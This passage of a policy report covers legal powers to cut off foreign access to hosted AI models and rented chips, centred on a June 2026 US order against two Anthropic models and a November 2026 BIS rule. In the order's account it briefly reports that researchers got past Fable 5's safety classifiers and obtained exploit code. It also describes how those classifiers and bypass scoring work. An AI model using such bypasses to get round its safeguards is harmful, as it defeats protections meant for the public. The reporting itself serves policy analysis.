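They may also fit AI models imperfectly. The 2009 opinion concerned fixed programs that process a customer's own data. An online spreadsheet returns the customer's figures in a new form, but an AI model may return instructions the customer has never seen. According to The National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014), a cloud provider becomes subject to the EAR if it sends the user any software or technology, and this exception is the starting point for the government's best argument.

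### When an answer is itself controlled technology

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might try to control. The ratings in the table summarize the arguments above and below.

| What the government controls | Who is affected | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Good: the weights are the technology itself |
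| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for something dangerous, such as code for a cyberattack | Arguable: an answer may be technology, and the provider does send it |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak: the user receives no part of the model |

The law best supports a control on model weights, which is also the control that would help the government least. It would not stop a foreign spy from using the model through an ordinary account, but it could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model. Rozenshtein points out that these might include people the company needs to repair the safeguards that worry the government.

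Controlling the model's answers is more promising. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while the EAR use "required". The control list already includes some equipment and software for breaking into computers. If Fable 5 wrote a foreign user detailed instructions for building such software, the text might be controlled technology. Release would not be in dispute, because the provider would have sent the text to the user.

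But this theory does not cover the clerk's summary of a hospital report. It could justify a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, if the provider could not reliably stop the model from giving dangerous answers. That justification depends on how well the safeguards work, which the government and Anthropic disputed in June 2026.

Harvard Law Review raises three further objections. Lutnick's letter covered the models without mentioning particular answers, and it did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone develop or use. Also, an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access to technology, which BIS does not count as a release. The government could avoid the first two objections by writing a more careful letter, so the theory is stronger than Lutnick's use of it. The third would still apply to any order that bans use in advance.

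The government could also point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. If a developer can reproduce much of what a model can do from enough of its answers, access to the model may eventually have the same effect as transferring it. Harvard Law Review replies that BIS does not treat object code as source code merely because someone might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

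The argument also covers too few people to support a general ban. Distillation takes a very large number of answers, so it could justify limits on heavy users or groups of linked accounts, but hardly on a clerk who sends ten questions a day. It also transfers the model's ability rather than its original weights, so the government would have to show that the legal meaning of technology includes that ability.

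Anthropic might have had a defence of its own, because the EAR do not cover published software. Harvard Law Review calls this exception "a plausible out". The defence looks weak for a hosted model like Fable 5, because many people could pay to use it but the company had not released the software to the public. It is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. BIS applied the same principle in the diffusion rule, which did not require licences for the weights of open models.

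Overall, the law supports controls on the weights and probably on some answers. It gives much weaker support to a general ban on foreign use, because BIS would have to depart from its own long-standing advice or argue that no safeguard short of a ban would work.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its legal platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026 and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). Legion argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

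People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. ECRA exempts export control decisions from most of that law, whether or not they involve AI. A plaintiff such as the company therefore has to show that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, which is usually harder than showing that the officials reasoned badly.

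The court never ruled on these arguments. Lutnick withdrew the controls and declared that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Legion then dropped the case, its law firm reported at the end of July (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The government therefore never had to defend its reading of the law, and can use it in another letter. A cutoff of a few weeks will often end before a court can decide whether it is lawful.

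### Sanctions, a new list entry and a new law

Sanctions avoid the argument over exports. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. President Trump used this law against the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, has also used it to bar American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. IEEPA would be a natural way to stop American developers from serving a named country, company or person, but it is a poor basis for an order against all foreigners, because most of them have nothing to do with any emergency.

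The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA, but not ECRA, to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Legion argued that Fable 5's answers were informational materials. The government could reply that the Treasury exempts only materials that already exist, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer asks. A court would then have to decide whether the Treasury's exemption is as wide as Congress intended.

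BIS could instead add AI models to its control list. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. BIS has used it before, in January 2020, for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. An entry for frontier models would require BIS to publish technical criteria, which would apply equally to every developer. That would answer the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic. But BIS would still have to show that using a listed model counts as exporting it.

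The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would change that part of the law by extending ECRA to foreigners who use a controlled item remotely over a network. According to BillTrack50, it would apply where such access poses a serious risk to national security. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). As of June 2026, that referral was still the last recorded action, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*.

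Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power, since Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. Senators McCormick and Wyden, who introduced the Senate version, also said that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and a 2025 bill is a weak guide to what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

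In its November 2026 rule, BIS got around this gap for rented chips by making the sale of the chips depend on who will use them. A sale abroad is plainly an export, so BIS does not have to treat the rental as one. It cannot easily do the same for a model that stays on servers in the United States, because there may be no shipment to attach a condition to.

### Voluntary agreements

The government can also get much of what it wants by asking. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its release. Officials and the developer can then choose "trusted partners" to use it early. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, he noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights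 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced the same day that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

A voluntary agreement can cut off foreign access whether or not that access legally counts as an export. It can also be more precise than an order, because the developer helps design it. But the customers it excludes have no government order to challenge in court, and the public may never learn its terms.

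Such agreements are also less voluntary than they sound. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. That threat works only as long as companies think a court might uphold another letter, or would rather comply than lose weeks of business challenging it in court.

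### What China, the EU and the UK could order

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, leaves less room for this kind of dispute because it covers services as well as goods and technologies. It applies both when an item leaves China and when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides it to a foreigner. Article 9 allows temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items. Article 12 lets the authorities notify an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item, much as an is-informed letter does. If they refuse the licence, the exporter can ask them to reconsider, but their second decision is final.

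China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology and several kinds of speech and language AI to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed a licence to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in a sale.

Beijing could therefore probably order DeepSeek or Alibaba to stop serving foreigners, and its legal power to do so is less in doubt than Washington's. A Chinese cutoff would have less effect, because foreigners already have the weights of many of the best Chinese models, but China could stop its developers from publishing the weights of future models.

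The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 defines exports to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. That wording may come closer to covering access than the American rules do, although the user of a hosted model still receives only answers. National authorities issue export licences and can in some cases require one for an item not on the EU's list. EU sanctions are more explicit. The October 2025 package against Russia bars European companies from providing artificial intelligence services to Russian companies or the Russian government.

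The United Kingdom's Export Control Order 2008 also covers electronic transfers and lets the government require a licence by notifying the exporter. The EU and the UK have fewer frontier developers to give orders to. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British order might reach its staff there and any weights they hold, but its parent company, which serves its models worldwide, is American.

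## The American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's letter but disputed the reasons for it. Its two newest models were offline worldwide for 18 days. This is the only full example of a state cutting off a hosted frontier model. Italy had blocked ChatGPT in 2023, although the research firm Gartner called the American order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Italy could block the service only for people in Italy, while the United States, as the developer's home state, could make Anthropic withdraw its models everywhere.

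### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. That spring, the company had kept an earlier Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Less than three months separated that decision from the public launch of Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

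The launch therefore depended on the safeguards, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block what appear to be harmful cybersecurity tasks. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so someone who gets slightly past them reaches only those requests. A "universal" bypass would be far worse because it would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities and give Fable 5's users much of what Mythos 5 can do.

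Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none found a universal bypass, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had also approved the release. Any such approval had no legal force. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made such testing voluntary, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it did not require the government's consent for a release. The order also gave developers no protection if officials later changed their minds.

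### Three days from release to order

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud sells Anthropic's models, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm or deny this to Congress in July, but said the government's decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

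An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release without success, which led to the letter (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market. It is unclear whether these were the same requests, or whether any of them came before the launch.

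Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

The company could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. American users lost Fable 5 and American security teams lost Mythos 5, though the company's older models kept running. That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, wrote to Lutnick asking for the restrictions to end.

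### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes from Lutnick's letter, Kessler's testimony and the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic gave its account in statements on 12 and 30 June.

| Point in dispute | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened up | Another company said it had broken through the safeguards on Mythos | The bypass was of Fable 5, and it gave access only to routine defensive work |
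| Who might exploit it | Military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern | No bypass disclosed to the company had led to a harmful result |
| Whether it added to what attackers already had | Lutnick gave no details in the letter | All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack |
| Who assessed the risk | The government, through its own evaluation | The government's own testers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |
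| What should follow | A lockdown until US national security systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks | No recall of a commercial model over one narrow bypass |

Anthropic has the better evidence on the examples in Amazon's report. The eight models it compared included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore have obtained the same results without using an American company's model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a large interest in the outcome, but the security experts who signed the letter to Lutnick sided with it.

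The comparison does not show what else the bypass might have allowed. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same weakness in Haiku's, because Fable 5 is much more capable. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass for every model in the industry. An official who had just learned of a partial bypass could reasonably have wanted time to find out whether it worked more broadly.

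That argument supports a short pause for all users, including Americans, while experts investigated. It gives less support to the government's decision to lift the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier barely changed the risk of an undiscovered universal bypass. Either officials were worried only about this one technique, which added little to what other models could do, or they accepted a partial remedy and the company's promise to cooperate.

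The role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, also weakens the government's case. Kessler told Congress that CAISI, not BIS, is responsible for assessing such risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the safeguards in place before the order and the new ones, and thought highly of both. If CAISI held that view before the order, Lutnick acted against the judgement of his own department's experts, but it may have reached that view only afterwards.

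A ban on all foreigners was much too broad for the stated worry about spies from a few countries, and it fits the official's other reason just as poorly. If American systems need a few weeks of repairs, the government should give the model to the people doing the repairs and keep it from anyone who might attack those systems, wherever they live.

### The return of service

In a second letter on Friday 26 June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 stayed off for everyone. Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards, because it had a short list of known users that officials could check name by name. They could not do this for the public using Fable 5.

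All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The original ban had also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, and they remained shut out. An attack on a foreign port or bank can easily harm American firms that depend on it, so excluding these defenders was bad for the United States too.

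Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. He listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a request
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these models and future ones
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic announced more specific commitments that day. It promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff to help test them. It also promised to report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, to share its reports on hostile groups before publishing them, and to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

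Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, and slightly later through the large cloud providers. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the old one. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing them back and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had no say in the settlement, and it gave them no protection.

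### What a narrower order would have needed

Something went wrong at nearly every stage, and most of the remedies would have been fairly simple.

| Stage | What went wrong | What would have narrowed the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Release, 9 June | Nobody had agreed what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing a model | A threshold set before the launch |
| Amazon's report | Anthropic got its evidence verbally and the letter lacked details | A written finding, a comparison with other models and a chance to reply |
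| Letter, 12 June | It covered all foreigners, though the stated worry was a few countries' spies | Limits on named countries or customers, or on cybersecurity work only |
| Shutdown, 12 June | Anthropic had about 90 minutes and could not tell users apart | Time to comply, and exemptions for staff and for customers it had already vetted |
| Exemptions, 26 June | Only American organisations qualified | A way for foreign defenders to apply |
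| Withdrawal, 30 June | Officials can repeat the order without warning | Published conditions, notice and a right of appeal |

The most practical alternative would have been to restrict cybersecurity requests from all users, whatever their nationality. The worry was about that kind of work, and Anthropic already had the means to restrict it. Even before the order, users complained that Fable 5 refused cybersecurity questions and passed them to weaker models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Anthropic could have sent all such requests to Opus 4.8 for two weeks while it trained the new classifier. Security teams would have lost a useful tool, but the insurance clerk in Nairobi could have kept summarising hospital reports. Officials reportedly asked for a pause or a withdrawal, a much larger concession for Anthropic to make.

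The choice of law may explain why the order took a different form. Export controls give the Commerce Department power over foreigners' access, if they apply to hosted models at all, but they are poorly suited to changing what a model will do for Americans. Officials who use an export law will tend to restrict access by nationality, even when the danger doesn't depend on the user's nationality.

Agreeing on a threshold is harder, because the industry has no common way to rate a bypass. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that Amazon reported would score low on the first two. Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Governments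 would need their own version, or at least a say in this one, since a developer has an interest in low scores.

An interagency review might have caught some of these problems. The State Department, for example, could have asked what would happen to allied governments and hospitals. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had skipped such a review and did not need one. The best argument for skipping it is speed, but officials had time to ask Anthropic for a pause, and calling the other departments need not take longer.

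Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

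### Requests in place of orders

By the time the order ended, the White House had also tried restricting a model by request. In late June, its cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. A source told CNN that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

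OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 returned. It expected to widen access within weeks and said that government selection of users should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The request avoided the worst faults of the order against Anthropic. Nobody lost a service they already used, and OpenAI did not have to work out who was foreign, because it started from a list of approved customers and added to it.

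Developers had previously chosen their own early users. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said in July that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. One source said developers would need explicit approval for each partner in future. The approvals would come through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse in which the government and companies jointly find and fix software flaws.

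A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The claim about future approvals comes from anonymous sources, so the rule may never have been that strict. But the denial is less convincing because OpenAI had already let the administration approve its customers. Insurance Journal (2026) had also concluded in mid-June that the administration was creating the licensing regime that its own executive order disclaimed.

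The administration completed its testing framework in August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports its main terms, based on accounts from people at the White House briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During a government review of up to 30 days before release, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Open models, which no government can withdraw after release, are exempt.

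It was also unclear who could become a trusted partner, including whether a foreign government could. In September, companies were still confused about how to join, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. An American firm that wants early access can at least lobby officials in Washington, but a hospital group in Spain would not know whom to ask or whether it was eligible.

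On 29 September, President Trump and six large AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These commitments concern how companies manage their own risks, and do little for foreign customers who want to know when they will get a new model or whether they could lose access again.

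### Whether foreigners now wait longer

Fable 5 came back on the same day in every country where Anthropic sells it, so foreign users of general-purpose models have not clearly ended up with worse terms. They face a new risk because the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls, but American customers share that risk as long as developers cannot separate the two groups.

Foreign organisations have had to wait longer than American ones for Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity models. Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). After the order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while the company was still discussing international partners with the government. In early July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the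 meantime. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, access was again limited to a set of American organisations, and the company said it was working with the government to add foreign partners as soon as possible.

The effect depends on the length of the delay, which nobody has promised to limit. On the trend AISI measured, a defender who gets each model three months late can automate cyber tasks about two-thirds as long as those possible with the current model. A two-week delay would make little difference.

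Allied governments also found that their access to unreleased models depended on Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A senior official said that American systems had to be secure first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June, so if that was the policy, it was either recent or allowed AISI to receive models soon after the US tests.

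The administration dropped the request within about three weeks. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October, in a story relayed by Reuters, that developers can again give AISI models before release without going against the White House's wishes (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Britain has regained roughly the access it had in the spring. But it never had a right to that access, which depended on the companies' willingness to share, and it has now seen that a request from Washington is enough to stop them.

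## Cutting off rented computing power in foreign data centres

The June 2026 order against Anthropic, and the White House requests that followed it, concerned models that their developers host. A company that loses access to those models can rent chips in a third country and use them to run an open-weight model or train its own. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent them, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

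Chinese developers relied heavily on this route. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. The US government had mostly chosen to allow this, for what Parekh considers good reasons. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, because of BIS's 2009 advice on rented computing, American rules did not stop a foreign data centre from serving customers who could not have bought its chips.

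### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms.

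The main provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, makes the sale of chips depend on who will use them. Suppose a Malaysian company rents out 1,000 H100s in its Johor data centre to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, and the Malaysian company now wants to buy more chips.

The subsidiary counts as Chinese because its parent company is Chinese. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It applies to these customers wherever the data centre is, although early coverage by Johnson described the restrictions as applying to data centres inside the embargoed countries.

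The seller needs a licence if, at the time of sale, it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides such customers with "significant" compute. American export regulations define knowledge to include being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. Sellers and data centres therefore have to investigate who owns the customers, directly or indirectly. BIS had already asked for some of this information in January 2026, when it required certain licence applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, according to the Federal Register. The November rule extends these enquiries to sales that previously needed no licence.

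Compute counts as significant above 12 million TPP in total. The Johor company's 1,000 H100s come to nearly 16 million TPP, so its next purchase needs a licence. The rule's wording appears to cover all advanced chips for that data centre, including those meant for Malaysian banks. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves companies from embargoed countries from the rest.

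Splitting the work between two buildings does not avoid the threshold if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H100s each would count as one if they were linked, but each would stay below the threshold if they were not.

The rule also covers changes of use. If the Johor company had bought its chips for local banks and later rented them to the Chinese developer, that change could require a licence, even though the chips had stayed where they were. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content is not available, so the rule still covers chips that are built into a server in another country.

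BIS gave data centres that were already serving such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to add or replace chips, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about whether past rentals were legal "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 advice may have to defend what they did before the rule existed.

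The rule has an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can also qualify for 30 more days.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the rule describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Qualifying companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt, but the seller must report the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one, which over time should give control of more of the region's chips to operators that Washington can give orders to.

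### The threshold in chips

The number of chips the threshold allows depends on each chip's TPP. Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds that assume a shortcut for skipping zeros, but TPP uses the speed without it. For an H100 this is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the headline figure, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide at most 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold.

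| Nvidia chip | Operations per second used for TPP | TPP | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion, 8-bit | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200, in an eight-chip server | 4,500 trillion, 8-bit | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300, in a 72-chip rack | 15,000 trillion, 4-bit | 60,000 | 200 |

BIS rates a chip by whichever type of operation gives it the highest score. The B300 gets its high rating from 4-bit arithmetic, which is used mainly for inference. For 8-bit work it is only slightly faster than a B200, so a customer who cannot use 4-bit numbers reaches the threshold with less usable computing power when renting B300s than when renting B200s. Three full racks of B300s would exceed the threshold.

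A cluster of 757 H100s is small by current standards and has less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the cluster would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the 2025 diffusion rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

It can still train a substantial model. The South Korean group that trained A.X K1 used 1,024 to 1,536 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, for about 73 days. At the same efficiency, the main part of that run would have taken 99 to 148 days on 757 chips. Adapting an existing open-weight model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so the threshold hardly limits this kind of work.

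The cluster's 757 chips could also run nearly 3,800 agents at once, assuming each chip can produce 1,000 tokens per second, half of that capacity is used, and each agent needs 100 tokens per second. The rate per chip is illustrative and depends heavily on the model. That many agents would be plenty for most companies but far too few for a developer with millions of customers.

The diffusion rule would have been more generous in one respect, since it would have let a buyer in most countries receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. But that limit applied to purchases, while the new one applies to the compute a data centre provides, so a company could comply with one and still exceed the other.

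The threshold may apply to all customers from the countries concerned together or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describes it as an aggregate for "companies" from those countries, while Wiley refers to compute provided to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, it is over the threshold on the first reading and far below it on the second. The word "aggregate" favours the first reading, but operators have good reason to ask BIS before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

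### Inference and hosted models

The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). But the legal test depends on how much compute the data centre provides and to whom, so the rule appears to cover inference as well as training. The exception for recommenders also suggests this, since a rule limited to training frontier models would have little need for that exception.

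The rule would probably restrict training more than inference. Networking several sites closely enough to train one model would probably make them count as linked data centres, but a developer can run copies of a finished model at many separate sites, each below the threshold. The developer would have to keep those sites from sharing work, which would waste some capacity, but its customers would hardly notice.

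The rule probably does not cover someone who only uses a hosted model. If a clerk in Shanghai sends a question to a model in Singapore, the model's provider rents or runs the chips, and the clerk's question uses a tiny part of them for a few seconds. Wiley finds that BIS has narrowed but not abandoned its long-standing view that remote use of hosted software is not an export.

Large business customers are a harder case because some providers reserve chips for those who need a guaranteed level of service. If a Chinese company reserved the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to run an American or Singaporean provider's model, the data centre would arguably be providing compute "for" that company, even though the company never held the weights or chose what ran on the chips. Reserved capacity can be measured, but it is much harder to determine how much compute a provider supplies to thousands of Chinese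 customers who use the same chips at different times.

### The first two weeks

Suppliers and lenders reacted before the February deadline and before any licence decision could have had much effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of this business may resume once BIS grants licences, so the figure may overstate the permanent loss.

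The effect on Chinese AI will be smaller than the loss of rented chips suggests, because developers can rearrange their work. SemiAnalysis expects them to train more at home and do more inference abroad. That would free chips in China for training, which the rule makes hardest to do abroad, but it would not give them more chips in total. Jing Yang of The Information thinks DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). If so, losing rented capacity will slow them down however well they use the rest.

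SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions on China, but in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), Patel and colleagues warned that poorly designed ones would damage American interests and that politicians were not thinking through the consequences. They also thought Congress was likely to pass the Remote Access Security Act or something similar. With such a law, BIS would no longer have to rely on the threat of withholding future chips.

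### Orders to American operators

The US government could also order American companies not to rent chips in their foreign data centres to certain customers. This would work quickly, even on chips that are already installed. Sanctions could provide the legal basis if the order named the customers.

Richardson and colleagues estimated how far such orders could reach. They collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and recorded each project's operator, the operator's home country and the cost. They weighted the projects by investment, as a rough substitute for computing power, because few operators publish how many chips they have. American companies operated projects that made up 48% of the total investment.

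The 48% figure is only a rough guide to AI chips. A billion dollars can buy a building full of ordinary servers or a much smaller number of AI processors. Public sources cover some countries better than others, and some announced projects may never open. A census of AI chips by operator would be better, but it would need information that companies keep private.

Even if the 48% figure is right, an order to American operators would leave barred customers with slightly more than half the market. Under the formula for imperfect substitutes, with σ at 5, losing the American operators would raise these customers' cost of computing power by about 18%. The increase would be larger at first if other operators had few chips to spare. A customer training a large model might also find that no other operator has a big enough cluster.

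The November rule and orders to operators complement each other, because the rule puts pressure on foreign operators that American orders cannot reach. But neither works if the operator wants to hide its customers or if the chips have gone somewhere else.

### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

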